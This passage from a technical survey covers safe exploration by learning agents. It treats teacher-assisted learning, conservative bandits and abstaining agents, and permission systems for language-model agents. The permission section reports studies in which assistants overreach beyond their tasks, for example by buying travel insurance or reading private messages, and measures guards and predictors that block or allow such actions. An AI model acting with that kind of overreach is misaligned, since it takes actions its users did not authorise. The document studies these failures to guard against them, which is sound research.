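The proof links this problem to ordinary learning through three reductions, each of which carries a guarantee from an easier problem to a harder one:

1. It starts with a learner that hears the right answer after every round. If the learner hears the answer in only k of T rounds on average, chosen at random, its limit on mistakes is T/k times the limit for k fully answered rounds.
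2. The distance check then limits the risk from each mistake to Lε, where ε is now the distance itself. This gives a limit R on the total added risk of catastrophe.
3. That limit holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, so it also applies to one that measures how far the agent's action shifts the next state away from where the teacher's action would have led. In the worst case, a shift costs all the remaining reward, so the agent loses at most (T + 1)R in total.

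With one feature, R falls as T^(−1/4), and the number of questions and the lost reward both grow as T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 32,000 questions and about 32,000 in lost reward, out of a possible 1,000,000. With ten features, both grow as T^(21/22), which is about 534,000, so the agent could lose more than half of the possible reward.

Plaut and colleagues say that this is the first guarantee of its kind for infinitely many states, but that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Listing the candidate policies takes too much computing, and the distance check assumes that the agent can recognise every unfamiliar state, which remains an open problem. A set of recorded decisions could reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

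### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's method needs no measure of distance. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing how actions change the state and how the teacher behaves. Kosoy assumes that the teacher, whom the paper calls an advisor, never takes an action that leads into a trap. Kosoy also assumes that in every state, the teacher takes one of the best long-term actions with a probability above some number ε.

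The agent periodically draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the teacher might take the same action in this state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates the action to the teacher, then updates its beliefs from what the teacher does and the state that follows.

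Suppose the agent wants to open a valve and has ten equally likely hypotheses about the teacher. Under nine of them, the teacher opens the valve on 5% of visits, and under the tenth, the teacher never opens it. The agent delegates to the teacher. If the teacher opens the valve even once, the agent can rule out the tenth hypothesis and open the valve itself from then on. If the teacher leaves it closed on 60 visits, the probability of the tenth hypothesis rises from 10% to 71%.

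A far-fetched hypothesis could block a useful action for a very long time, so the agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. This creates a risk of discarding the true one, with a probability of at most η(N − 1). With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, the risk is at most 0.9%. Kosoy also shows that each delegation reduces the agent's uncertainty by an average of at least an amount proportional to ηε. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the number of delegations is at most proportional to

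ln N / (ηε).

With ε = 0.1, this is about 23,000 before a constant factor. Halving η halves the risk and doubles this number.

The agent also learns from the states it reaches, so its average reward approaches the best possible, even if the teacher does much worse. An agent that always delegated would do only as well as the teacher. If no action leads to a trap, for example, a teacher who acts at random meets both of Kosoy's conditions but earns a mediocre reward.

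Kosoy's bounds depend on the horizon H, the number of rounds ahead that rewards count. The bound on delegations grows as H^(1/4) and the bound on lost reward as H^(3/4). These factors are about 32 and 32,000 when H is a million. Both bounds also grow as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so having 100 hypotheses multiplies them by 1,000. The analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

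### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of world models, which could include every model that a computer can simulate. A model's predictions may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent also has a list of models of the teacher. Cohen and Hutter assume that each list contains the true model.

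At each step, the agent ranks the world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Suppose there are three models and two policies, with these expected rewards.

| Model | Probability | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
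| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses A, whose worst result in those models is 0.8. With β = 0.95, it considers all three and chooses B, because A could earn as little as 0.1 in the third.

A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so it needs the teacher to show it better policies. At each step it draws one world model and one teacher model from its beliefs and calculates the value that teacher would earn in that world. It defers to the teacher if this value exceeds its worst-case value by more than a random amount, such as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If the teacher would earn 0.9 and the worst case for B is 0.5, the agent defers with 20% probability. It always defers when its worst-case value is zero.

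Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy is eventually at least as high as the teacher's and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. However, Plaut and colleagues point out that this kind of guarantee compares the two policies from the agent's current position, so an agent that had already broken the machine would satisfy it.

Another theorem covers mistakes that cannot be undone. For any event in a broad class, a high enough β ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, either the teacher causes the event first or it never happens. The designers don't have to describe the event, so the guarantee also covers failures in that class that nobody has thought of.

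A twin of the true world model shows why pessimism can have this effect. The twin is identical except that all reward stops once the event occurs. Until the event occurs, both models fit the record equally well, so no evidence can lower the twin's probability relative to the true model's. If the twin starts out 1/99 as likely as the true model, it can end up with 1% of the agent's belief, and the agent then keeps considering it only if β is at least 0.99. While the agent considers the twin, the worst case for any policy that causes the event is very bad.

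More pessimism also means more missed opportunities. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good. Their agent is hard to use mainly because computing probabilities over such a long list is generally intractable. They present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### How the assumptions compare

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Computing |
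|---|---|---|---|
| Vote and distance check, fixed inputs | Local generalisation and a known, learnable class of teacher policies | Total added risk of catastrophe approaches zero | Needs a large list of candidate policies |
| Vote and distance check, changing states | The same, with local generalisation for the next state | Average reward approaches at least the teacher's | Needs the same kind of list |
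| Delegative reinforcement learning | A finite list of hypotheses, and a teacher who never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Average reward approaches the best possible | Feasible for short lists |
| Pessimistic agent | World and teacher models on countable lists | Policy value eventually at least matches the teacher's, and new kinds of failure are unlikely | Generally intractable |

The choice depends partly on what the designer knows. A designer who can list a few dozen ways a machine might work could use Kosoy's method, but no one could list every way a hospital might work. The distance check doesn't need such a list, though it becomes impractical with more than a few features.

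### A fallible, inconsistent or slow teacher

Plaut and colleagues measure regret relative to the teacher, so their guarantee gives almost no protection if the teacher is careless. A doctor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 10,000 rounds, and an agent with zero regret would do no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no teacher is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent for that task.

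Kosoy's method can magnify a teacher's errors. It treats any action the teacher might take as safe, however rarely the teacher takes it. If the teacher opens a dangerous valve by accident on one visit in a thousand, the agent may conclude that opening it on every visit is safe. The pessimistic agent has a related weakness, because once the teacher has caused an event, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid causing it again.

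It may be safer for the agent to ask the teacher "What would you do?" than "May I do this?". Cohen and Hutter warn that a teacher who watches the agent and steps in when something looks wrong may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions. The same teacher might never carry out that sequence, because it is too complicated to do by accident.

In Plaut and colleagues' models, the teacher always gives the same answer for the same input. If a doctor occasionally gives a wrong answer, the vote can still be correct, because a wrong answer lowers a candidate's weight without eliminating it. But if the agent also stores the wrong answer, that answer supports the wrong action for every nearby input, and only the vote can then prevent the mistake. Kosoy's method and the pessimistic agent both allow a teacher who chooses at random among several actions. Cohen and Hutter's teacher models can also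 depend on the whole history, so they could represent a parent who grows more lenient over the years.

Answering 100,000 questions at ten seconds each would take a doctor 278 hours, or about seven working weeks, spread over the whole run. All these methods assume the teacher responds before anything else happens. If a reply takes an hour and the patient can't wait, the agent needs something safe to do in the meantime.

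## Relying on a known safe action when nobody can be asked

When no teacher can answer, an agent may have a default action it knows is acceptable, such as showing a company's current web page or leaving a machine switched off. It can take the default often enough to offset any losses from trying other actions, or whenever a situation looks too unfamiliar.

### Saving up for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company whose web page brings in steady revenue. The manager suspects that other designs would earn more, but the company can't afford to be more than 10% behind its usual revenue at any time. If μ₀ is the default's average reward and α is the tolerated loss, then after every round t the average rewards of the actions taken so far must add up to at least

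(1 − α) μ₀ t.

The budget is the amount by which the total exceeds this minimum. Suppose μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1. Each default round earns 0.5 and raises the minimum by 0.45, so it adds 0.05 to the budget. A new action might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.45. The agent can therefore first try a new action after nine default rounds. By then it has earned 4.5, which is 90% of what ten default rounds would earn.

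The paper's algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the action with the highest plausible reward. It then calculates the budget as if this action and all the new actions tried so far had their lowest plausible rewards. If that budget isn't negative, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the default. Good results raise an action's lowest plausible reward, which also raises the value of its past trials and leaves more budget for further trials.

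Suppose there is one new action with an average reward of 0.6, and the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 1. With the simpler of the paper's two margins of error, at 95% confidence, the action's lowest plausible reward stays at zero for about the first 92 trials, so the agent tries it only once in ten rounds during that time. If the readings keep averaging 0.6, the agent takes the default about 1,470 times, all within roughly the first 2,100 rounds. By being this cautious, the agent loses about 147 in reward, however long the run lasts.

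An agent could instead save up the whole budget first and then experiment freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the regret bound by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. For Conservative UCB, with K new actions and n rounds, the bound is proportional to

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically. The first term is the usual regret of a bandit and the second is the price of the constraint. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a price of this kind, even if the constraint applies only at the end of the run. If an opponent sets the rewards, the price of their method grows with 1/(αμ₀)², or 400 in the example, and they don't know whether a better method exists.

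In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extend the idea to choices that depend on context, such as which advertisement to show a visitor. Their agent estimates a set of weights that link features to reward, and departs from the default only if the constraint would hold even under the worst plausible weights. They prove that the number of rounds spent on the default stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the run. In 1,000 simulated runs with 100 actions, their agent always met the constraint. An agent without the check often broke it in the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small.

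### A limit on lost reward is not a prohibition

A conservative bandit limits how much reward the agent loses, but it doesn't forbid any action. If the default is a cartoon rated 0.5, the recommender may still show a slasher film on the tenth evening. If the child rates that film 0.9, the budget goes up by 0.45, and the recommender can experiment even more. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) distinguishes conservative bandits from methods with a separate cost budget and from safe bandits, which enforce their limit in every round.

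Some versions are stricter about reward. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), the agent must earn at least a share 1 − α of the default's reward in every round, so earlier good rounds can't make up for a bad one. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the agent receives instead of their averages, with health care and investment in mind. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers agents that show two items at once and learn which one the user prefers. A pair counts as being as good as its better item, so the agent can test any item by showing it next to the default. This is reasonable for a shopping page, but not where the user might choose a harmful item, such as a child offered a cartoon and a slasher film.

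The budget also depends on a known worst case. If a new action could earn as little as −100 instead of 0, the agent in the first example would need 2,009 default rounds before its first trial. With no limit on the possible loss, it could never try a new action.

### Committing or abstaining

Liaw and Plaut (2026) study losses without a limit in *Learning When Not to Learn*. Their agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations but may fail elsewhere. In each round, the agent sees an input x (a list of n numbers) and either abstains or commits to following the existing policy. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns a reward r(x) that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent sees a noisy reading of this reward only if it commits.

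The input at zero represents the familiar situation, and ‖x‖ is the distance of any other input x from it. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing has a positive reward at the familiar input, and that this reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. They measure regret against making the better choice for every input.

An agent that commits in the first round without looking at the input can have infinite expected regret. Suppose the true reward is r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖. Committing then loses at least L‖x‖ − 1 compared with abstaining, so the expected regret from the first round is at least

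L · E(‖x‖) − 1.

This is infinite if the average distance is infinite, which can happen even though every distance is finite. Suppose the distance is above 10 in 10% of rounds, above 100 in 1%, above 1,000 in 0.1%, and so on. Each tenfold range then adds about 2.3 to the average, and there are infinitely many ranges. Later rounds can't make up for the loss, because regret in a round is never negative. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first only delays the problem.

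But caution can't help if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose all the inputs in a run of T rounds are at distance T, and there are two possibilities. Committing earns either 1 every time or 1 − LT every time. Until the agent commits, it sees the same thing in both cases, so it has the same probability q of ever committing. If committing is good, an agent that never commits loses T, so the expected regret is at least (1 − q)T. If committing is bad, a single commitment loses LT − 1, so the expected regret is at least q(LT − 1). The average over the two cases is therefore at least

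½ [ (1 − q)T + q(LT − 1) ] ≥ ½ min(T, LT − 1).

This grows in proportion to T whatever q is, so in at least one of the two cases the agent's average regret per round doesn't approach zero. (The last line of the printed proof multiplies by the smaller of q and 1 − q, which would give zero for an agent that never commits. Using the weighted average fixes this.)

### A trusted region divided into cells

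Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only near the familiar input. The designer chooses a trusted region around it and divides the region into cells of width w. In their main theorem, for T rounds and n features, the region has radius ln T and w is T^(−1/(n+2)). For a million rounds and one feature, the region extends 13.8 units in each direction and has about 2,760 cells.

In each round, the agent follows these rules:

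1. If the input is outside the trusted region, it abstains.
2. If the input is in a cell where evidence already shows that committing is harmful, it abstains.
3. Otherwise it commits and uses the reward to update the average for that cell.

The evidence shows harm when

μ̂ + γ(k) + L√n w < 0,

where μ̂ is the average reward in the cell so far and γ(k) is the margin of error after k commitments. The last term allows for differences between inputs in the same cell. An untried cell has an infinite margin, so the agent always commits the first time it meets one. The agent is therefore cautious about distance but, like the Zork agent, optimistic about anything it hasn't tried inside the region.

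Mild harm can cause a larger total loss than severe harm because it is harder to tell apart from noise. For example, suppose L is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and there is one feature and a million rounds. The margin is then about 10.6/√k. If committing in a cell earns −5 on average, the agent typically stops after five commitments, having lost 25. If it earns −0.5, the agent needs about 467 commitments to stop and loses about 234.

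No single commitment can lose much more than L times the radius of the trusted region, which is 13.8 in this example. The radius grows with the length of the run because a longer run gives more rounds to make up for a loss. Plaut's earlier algorithm with a teacher instead becomes more careful in longer runs.

### The regret bound and the number of features

If inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most proportional to

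(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The first term covers learning inside the trusted region. The second covers good opportunities the agent misses outside it, each of which costs at most 1. For any fixed distribution, both terms grow more slowly than T.

An agent that always abstains has regret of at most T, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. The table leaves out constants, sets L + σ² to 1 and ignores the second term.

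| Features | Cells for a million rounds | Main growth rate | Rounds before the bound falls below T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,760 | T^(2/3) | 24 million |
| 2 | 600,000 | T^(3/4) | about 10²⁰ |
| 10 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | T^(11/12) | about 10³⁹⁰ |

With ten features, there are so many cells that the agent will rarely meet the same one twice unless the inputs are tightly clustered. It then keeps committing in untried cells without building up evidence against any of them. Liaw and Plaut note that the algorithm wastes information, because a result in one cell is also evidence about its neighbours. They suggest that using this evidence, and expanding the trusted region around cells that prove good, could improve the rate.

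The second term can also be large when distant inputs are common. For a standard Cauchy distribution, which has no finite average distance, 4.6% of inputs fall outside the trusted region in a run of a million rounds. Cutting this to 2.3% would require a run of about 10¹² rounds, because the radius grows so slowly. A designer who knows the distribution can choose a larger region, but this makes the possible losses larger.

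### Simulations

Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm with one feature and up to 500,000 rounds, running each test ten times. They drew inputs from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or a standard Cauchy distribution. Committing earned either 1 for every input or 1 − |x|, which is positive only within one unit of the familiar input. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that explores without regard to distance.

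Both learning algorithms did well when committing always earned 1. They also did well with the 1 − |x| reward and normal inputs, since very distant inputs were too rare to matter. With the same reward and Cauchy inputs, Lipschitz UCB1 had very high regret, while the cautious algorithm still learned where to commit.

The size of the rare inputs explains this difference. Among 500,000 Cauchy draws, the largest is typically about 460,000 units from zero. Committing once on that input would lose more than three times the roughly 140,000 that a perfect agent could earn in the whole run. The cautious algorithm abstains beyond 13.1 units, so it avoids such losses without having to learn about them.

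These tests suit the algorithm because they use a single feature, and distance from the familiar input determines harm. Liaw and Plaut also didn't compare the algorithm with another risk-sensitive method, saying they could find none that allowed a fair comparison.

### Losses that a prohibition would rule out

A strict prohibition on harmful commitments would restrict Liaw and Plaut's agent to committing on the familiar input, the only one where it can already show that committing is harmless. It would then learn nothing about any other input. The agent knows that the reward at the familiar input is positive but not how positive. If the reward there is 0.001 and L is 1, committing may be harmful just 0.002 units away.

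Their agent learns by accepting losses it can make up later. If a reward of −5 represents an injured patient, the agent in the earlier example injures five patients before it stops committing in that cell, and it may do the same in other cells. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable in every run, because a long enough run can make up for any fixed amount. In practice, later gains can make up for lost money but not for a patient's death.

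Both a conservative bandit and this algorithm can detect harm only through the reward, so neither would detect that a film the child enjoyed was forbidden. If the parent left labels, the designer can let the agent experiment only with films that the learned boundary classifies as permitted. Safe bandits with a fallback action do keep a limit separate from the reward, but they usually assume that the size of any single violation is bounded.

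### When doing nothing does harm

This approach depends on the default action being safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a cleaning robot can usually stop without hurting anyone, but a car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. They discuss methods that penalise an agent for making the world differ from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. If doing nothing would lead to a crash, such a method penalises the agent for preventing it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that comparing each step with inaction may discourage agents from acting when safety requires it.

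Medicine has the same problem. *PReMind* (2026), which grades advice about hazards, rates forbidding an optional step as minor harm but forbidding an urgent, lifesaving one as critical. Liaw and Plaut's agent would not make this distinction because it assigns abstaining a reward of 0 for every patient. Suppose an emergency patient's outcome is worth −5 without treatment and −3 with it. The agent compares the −3 with 0 instead of −5, so it learns to withhold treatment, which leaves each such patient worse off by 2.

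"Doing nothing" can mean that a deployed agent abstains or that nobody deployed it at all, and the outcomes can differ. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call an agent's performance detrimental if it is worse than what would have happened had nobody deployed the agent. Without self-driving software, a person would usually be driving the car. If the software abstains halfway round a bend, nobody is driving, so the outcome can be far worse than if the software had never been installed.

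A better default for these cases is an active policy, such as slowing down and stopping at the roadside, or giving a patient the standard treatment. A conservative bandit already has an active default, which is whatever the company did before. But experts have to design such a policy, and Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans call this an open problem for tasks that need continuous control. The agent must also switch to the default before it is too late, as with the robot in the corridor. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions change the state, returning to the default may not rebuild the budget immediately.

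Sometimes there is no safe default and the agent can only guess, as with Kosoy's two levers. An unfamiliar medical emergency can come close to this, because treating the patient and withholding treatment may each be fatal. Abstaining is then also a guess, and the agent needs information from another source, such as earlier cases or a person who can respond in time.

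## Learning what users allow language-model agents to do

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email account, a calendar or a payment service. Many agents ask the user before reading a private file, sending a message or spending money. Each answer labels an action as permitted or forbidden, like the parent's labels for films, and the agent can collect these labels during ordinary use.

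Suppose an assistant is booking a trip and asks to open a scan of the user's passport. The context is the user, the task and the tool that will receive the data. The action is opening the file, and the label is the user's yes or no. The same user might allow it for an airline and refuse it for a restaurant-booking tool. If the action is sending a message, it includes the recipient and the text, and if it is a purchase, it includes the amount.

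A single approval doesn't show how far the permission extends. If a user lets the assistant message a roommate about a ride to the airport, the approval might cover only that message, any message to the roommate, or any message about the trip. Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A developer who stops an agent from deleting a test may want to keep that test, or may object to deleting any test just because it fails.

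The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. If the agent records only the tool and the decision, it loses most of this context, and two sensible decisions can seem contradictory.

### Predicting a user's answer

An agent that could predict a user's answers to permission questions would need to ask fewer of them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 adults in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions, covering areas such as travel, health and finance. Each question described a task for the assistant and the data a tool requested to carry it out. For each kind of data, the participant could choose to always share it, share it but be asked next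 time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it. In five of the questions, the tool also requested data it didn't need.

On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of the data and "never share" for 10.7%. The rate for "always share" ranged from 22.2% in finance to 55.6% in entertainment. Nearly half of participants (46.3%) approved requests at similar rates in every area. Among pairs of people who answered the same questions, 69.7% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types.

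The predictor combines two methods that use these patterns. One is collaborative filtering, which is common in recommender systems and predicts a user's choice from the choices of similar users. It learns a list of numbers for each user and another for each request, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score. A higher score means that the user is more likely to approve the request.

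The other method uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Its prompt contains the user's age range, education, gender, attitudes to privacy and AI, and earlier permission decisions. The model uses these decisions as examples without retraining (in-context learning), so it can predict permissions for kinds of data that no user has judged before, which collaborative filtering can't do. The combined predictor adds the most confident collaborative predictions, covering 35% of requests, to the prompt as extra examples. Adding all the collaborative predictions made the combined predictor less accurate.

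For testing, Wu and colleagues counted only "always share" and "never share" as answers. This left 7,563 decisions from 181 people, 5,244 of them approvals and 2,319 refusals. They divided the questions into five groups and predicted the answers in each group from those in the other four.

| Method | Accuracy, all decisions | Refusals wrongly allowed | Approvals wrongly blocked | Accuracy, confident decisions | Share that were confident |
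|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Language model | 84.4% | 17.9% | 14.6% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Combined | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Over all decisions, the combined predictor made about 350 false permissions and 780 false prohibitions. The two error rates are almost equal, so false prohibitions were more numerous only because users approved more actions than they refused.

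The accuracy of 94.4% applies to only about a quarter of the decisions, and the user would still have to make the rest. There were about 110 errors in 1,960 decisions, but the paper's text doesn't report how many were false permissions. Collaborative filtering alone was slightly more accurate on slightly more decisions, so the combined predictor's advantage is in the less certain cases and new kinds of data.

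With no record of a user's earlier decisions, the combined predictor was right 66.9% of the time. With one to four earlier queries, it was right 77.7% of the time. A single query often supplied several labels because it involved several kinds of data. The share of refusals wrongly allowed fell from 30.6% to 25.4%, and the share of approvals wrongly blocked fell from 34.3% to 20.9%.

An agent that allowed everything would have been right 69.3% of the time, more often than the predictor with no history. But it would have given 2,319 false permissions, compared with about 710 for the predictor. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it weights both kinds of error equally.

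The errors also varied by user and by kind of request. The combined predictor made no mistakes for 12.7% of users, but it was right only 49% of the time for one user who shared freely in some areas and rarely in others. It blocked 87.5% of the requests for payment details that users would have allowed. In the social domain, it allowed 23.3% of the requests that users would have refused.

Wu and colleagues also excluded the hardest cases from the test, which were both forms of the answer "ask me next time" and made up more than half of the original answers. The reported accuracy therefore applies only to decisions that people were willing to make permanent. In use, an agent would also receive requests about which the user is undecided.

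### Approving each action or writing rules

Users can also write rules instead of leaving the agent to infer them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two alternatives. 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were needed for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were what Yan calls overreach, actions that went beyond the tasks, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages.

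The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

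| | Approve each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

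The rules gave weak protection mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules referred the other 199 to the participants, who explicitly approved 133, about 90% of all the cases that went ahead.

Participants who set rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for those who decided on each action individually. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because people who set a rule to "never" received no requests of that kind to refuse. But even when the automatic outcomes are counted as answers, the rate for the group with rules is 60.4%. The study can't show what caused the rest of the gap.

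Users also wouldn't always forbid overreach. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action allowed it. They may have wanted the assistant to make the call. Without this action, the approval rates are 32% for that group and 61% for the group with rules, so the gap doesn't depend on it. However, the participants had no real money or data at stake, and might have been more careful if they had.

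A user can write the right rule and still get errors, because software must also judge which actions the rule covers. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by their consequences. Under a simulated "never" rule, it missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

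In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems and tried five commercial agents. The commercial agents mostly relied on frequent requests for approval or on automated review that users could barely see or control. The proposed systems were designed for little user effort, precisely defined rules or predictable enforcement, but none achieved all three.

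### Tired and careless approvals

An agent that learned from Yan's participants would treat all 133 approvals as evidence that overreach is permitted. Yet participants approved 24 of the 56 requests for which they had answered "never" when asked about similar actions before the simulated day. Some may have reconsidered once they saw the details, while others may have approved them without much thought. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

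Careless approvals are wrong labels, but they differ from the occasional random mistakes discussed earlier because they nearly all go in the same direction. Suppose a user properly considers a request with probability a and otherwise approves it automatically. The user then approves every permitted action, and a forbidden one with probability 1 − a. One approval therefore multiplies the odds that the action is permitted by

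1 / (1 − a).

If the user considers 90% of requests, each approval multiplies the odds that the action is permitted by 10. If the user considers only 30%, the factor is 1.43, and even five approvals multiply the odds by only about 6. Five approvals from one evening when the user was tired are weaker evidence still, because they aren't independent. In this model, a single refusal proves that the action is forbidden, since the user never refuses without thinking. An agent that only counts answers ignores this difference between approvals and refusals.

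Careless approval also affects when the agent should ask at all. As before, p is the probability that an action is forbidden, L the cost of a false permission and G the cost of a false prohibition. If interrupting the user costs c and the user always answers correctly, the agent should ask when

c/L < p < 1 − c/G.

With L = 10, G = 1 and c = 0.2, the agent should ask whenever p is between 2% and 80%. But if the user approves 40% of forbidden requests, the expected loss from asking rises to c + 0.4pL, and the agent should ask only when p is between 3.3% and 16%. Above 16%, it should block the action without asking, although an attentive user would probably have allowed many of these actions.

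### Storing lessons from earlier tasks

Some systems turn feedback into written lessons that the agent uses in later tasks. Salerno and colleagues describe one, Hedwig, which learns guidelines from developers' decisions and uses them to adjust the points at which a coding agent asks for further input.

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate system. After each task, the system examines the agent's actions and the feedback that followed. It then updates its safety instructions, its memory of past experience, its procedures for recurring situations, its policy on high-risk actions and its rules for using a guard, which is a separate model that judges whether an action is safe. If the agent sent a confidential report to the wrong person, for example, the system might store the lesson that permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it. Stored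 lessons leave out details such as the name of the task so that they apply more widely.

The guard changes more slowly. The system retrains it on accumulated feedback and penalizes it more for approving an unsafe action than for blocking a safe one. Cheng and colleagues tested the system on a sequence of 1,024 tasks, in which each lesson could affect only later tasks.

| Version | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
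|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strongest earlier method | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| Updates to stored lessons only | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| Updates to stored lessons and guard | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Compared with the strongest earlier method, the full system reduced the rate of unsafe outcomes by about 10 percentage points and raised the task completion rate by about 12 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from stored lessons.

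These figures measure task outcomes, not how often the system misjudged what was permitted. A task can fail because the system blocked a permitted action or because the agent wasn't capable of completing it. The feedback came from the benchmarks' own scoring, which is consistent. The experiment therefore shows that stored lessons can help when the feedback is reliable, but not that they would help when the user approves requests without reading them.

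### Limiting permissions to the task

An agent can also start each task with only the permissions it needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a classifier to predict from a task's description which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The predicted permissions work as a mask, since the agent can't use a tool without the matching permission.

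The classifier requires more confidence for riskier permissions. In the main comparison, it granted high-risk permissions only at 70% confidence or higher, medium-risk ones at 50% and low-risk ones at 30%. Noyan trained it on 500 tasks labelled according to an invented company's policy and tested it on another 100. He compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger language model that received six examples in its prompt.

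| | Trained classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks missing a necessary permission | 21% | 11% |

The trained classifier made fewer false permissions than the language model but more false prohibitions. Lowering the classifier's thresholds to 50%, 30% and 10% reduced the share of tasks missing a permission from 21% to 16%, but raised the average risk score of the unnecessary permissions from 0.63 to 0.97. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that practical use required fewer than 10% of tasks to be missing a permission and an average precision (the share of granted permissions that were necessary) of at least 0.90. Neither model met both requirements at any setting tested.

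Noyan also reports that limits based on an employee's department removed 27.9% of the risk of granting every permission, and that adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. This measure counts withholding a necessary permission as a reduction in risk, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

The labels show what a task requires, which may differ from what a user wants. A tax return may require a social security number that the user would rather enter by hand. An agent could use the classifier to rule out unnecessary permissions and the user's own decisions to rule out unwanted ones.

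### When users change their minds

A label can be right when the user gives it and wrong a year later. Suppose that each month, a user has a 2% chance of switching from yes to no, or from no to yes, about some kind of request. The probability that a label still holds after t months is

½ (1 + 0.96ᵗ),

which is about 81% after a year. A change of mind can leave the version space empty, just as a mistaken label can. Giving older labels less weight helps, but it also means that the agent has to ask more often.

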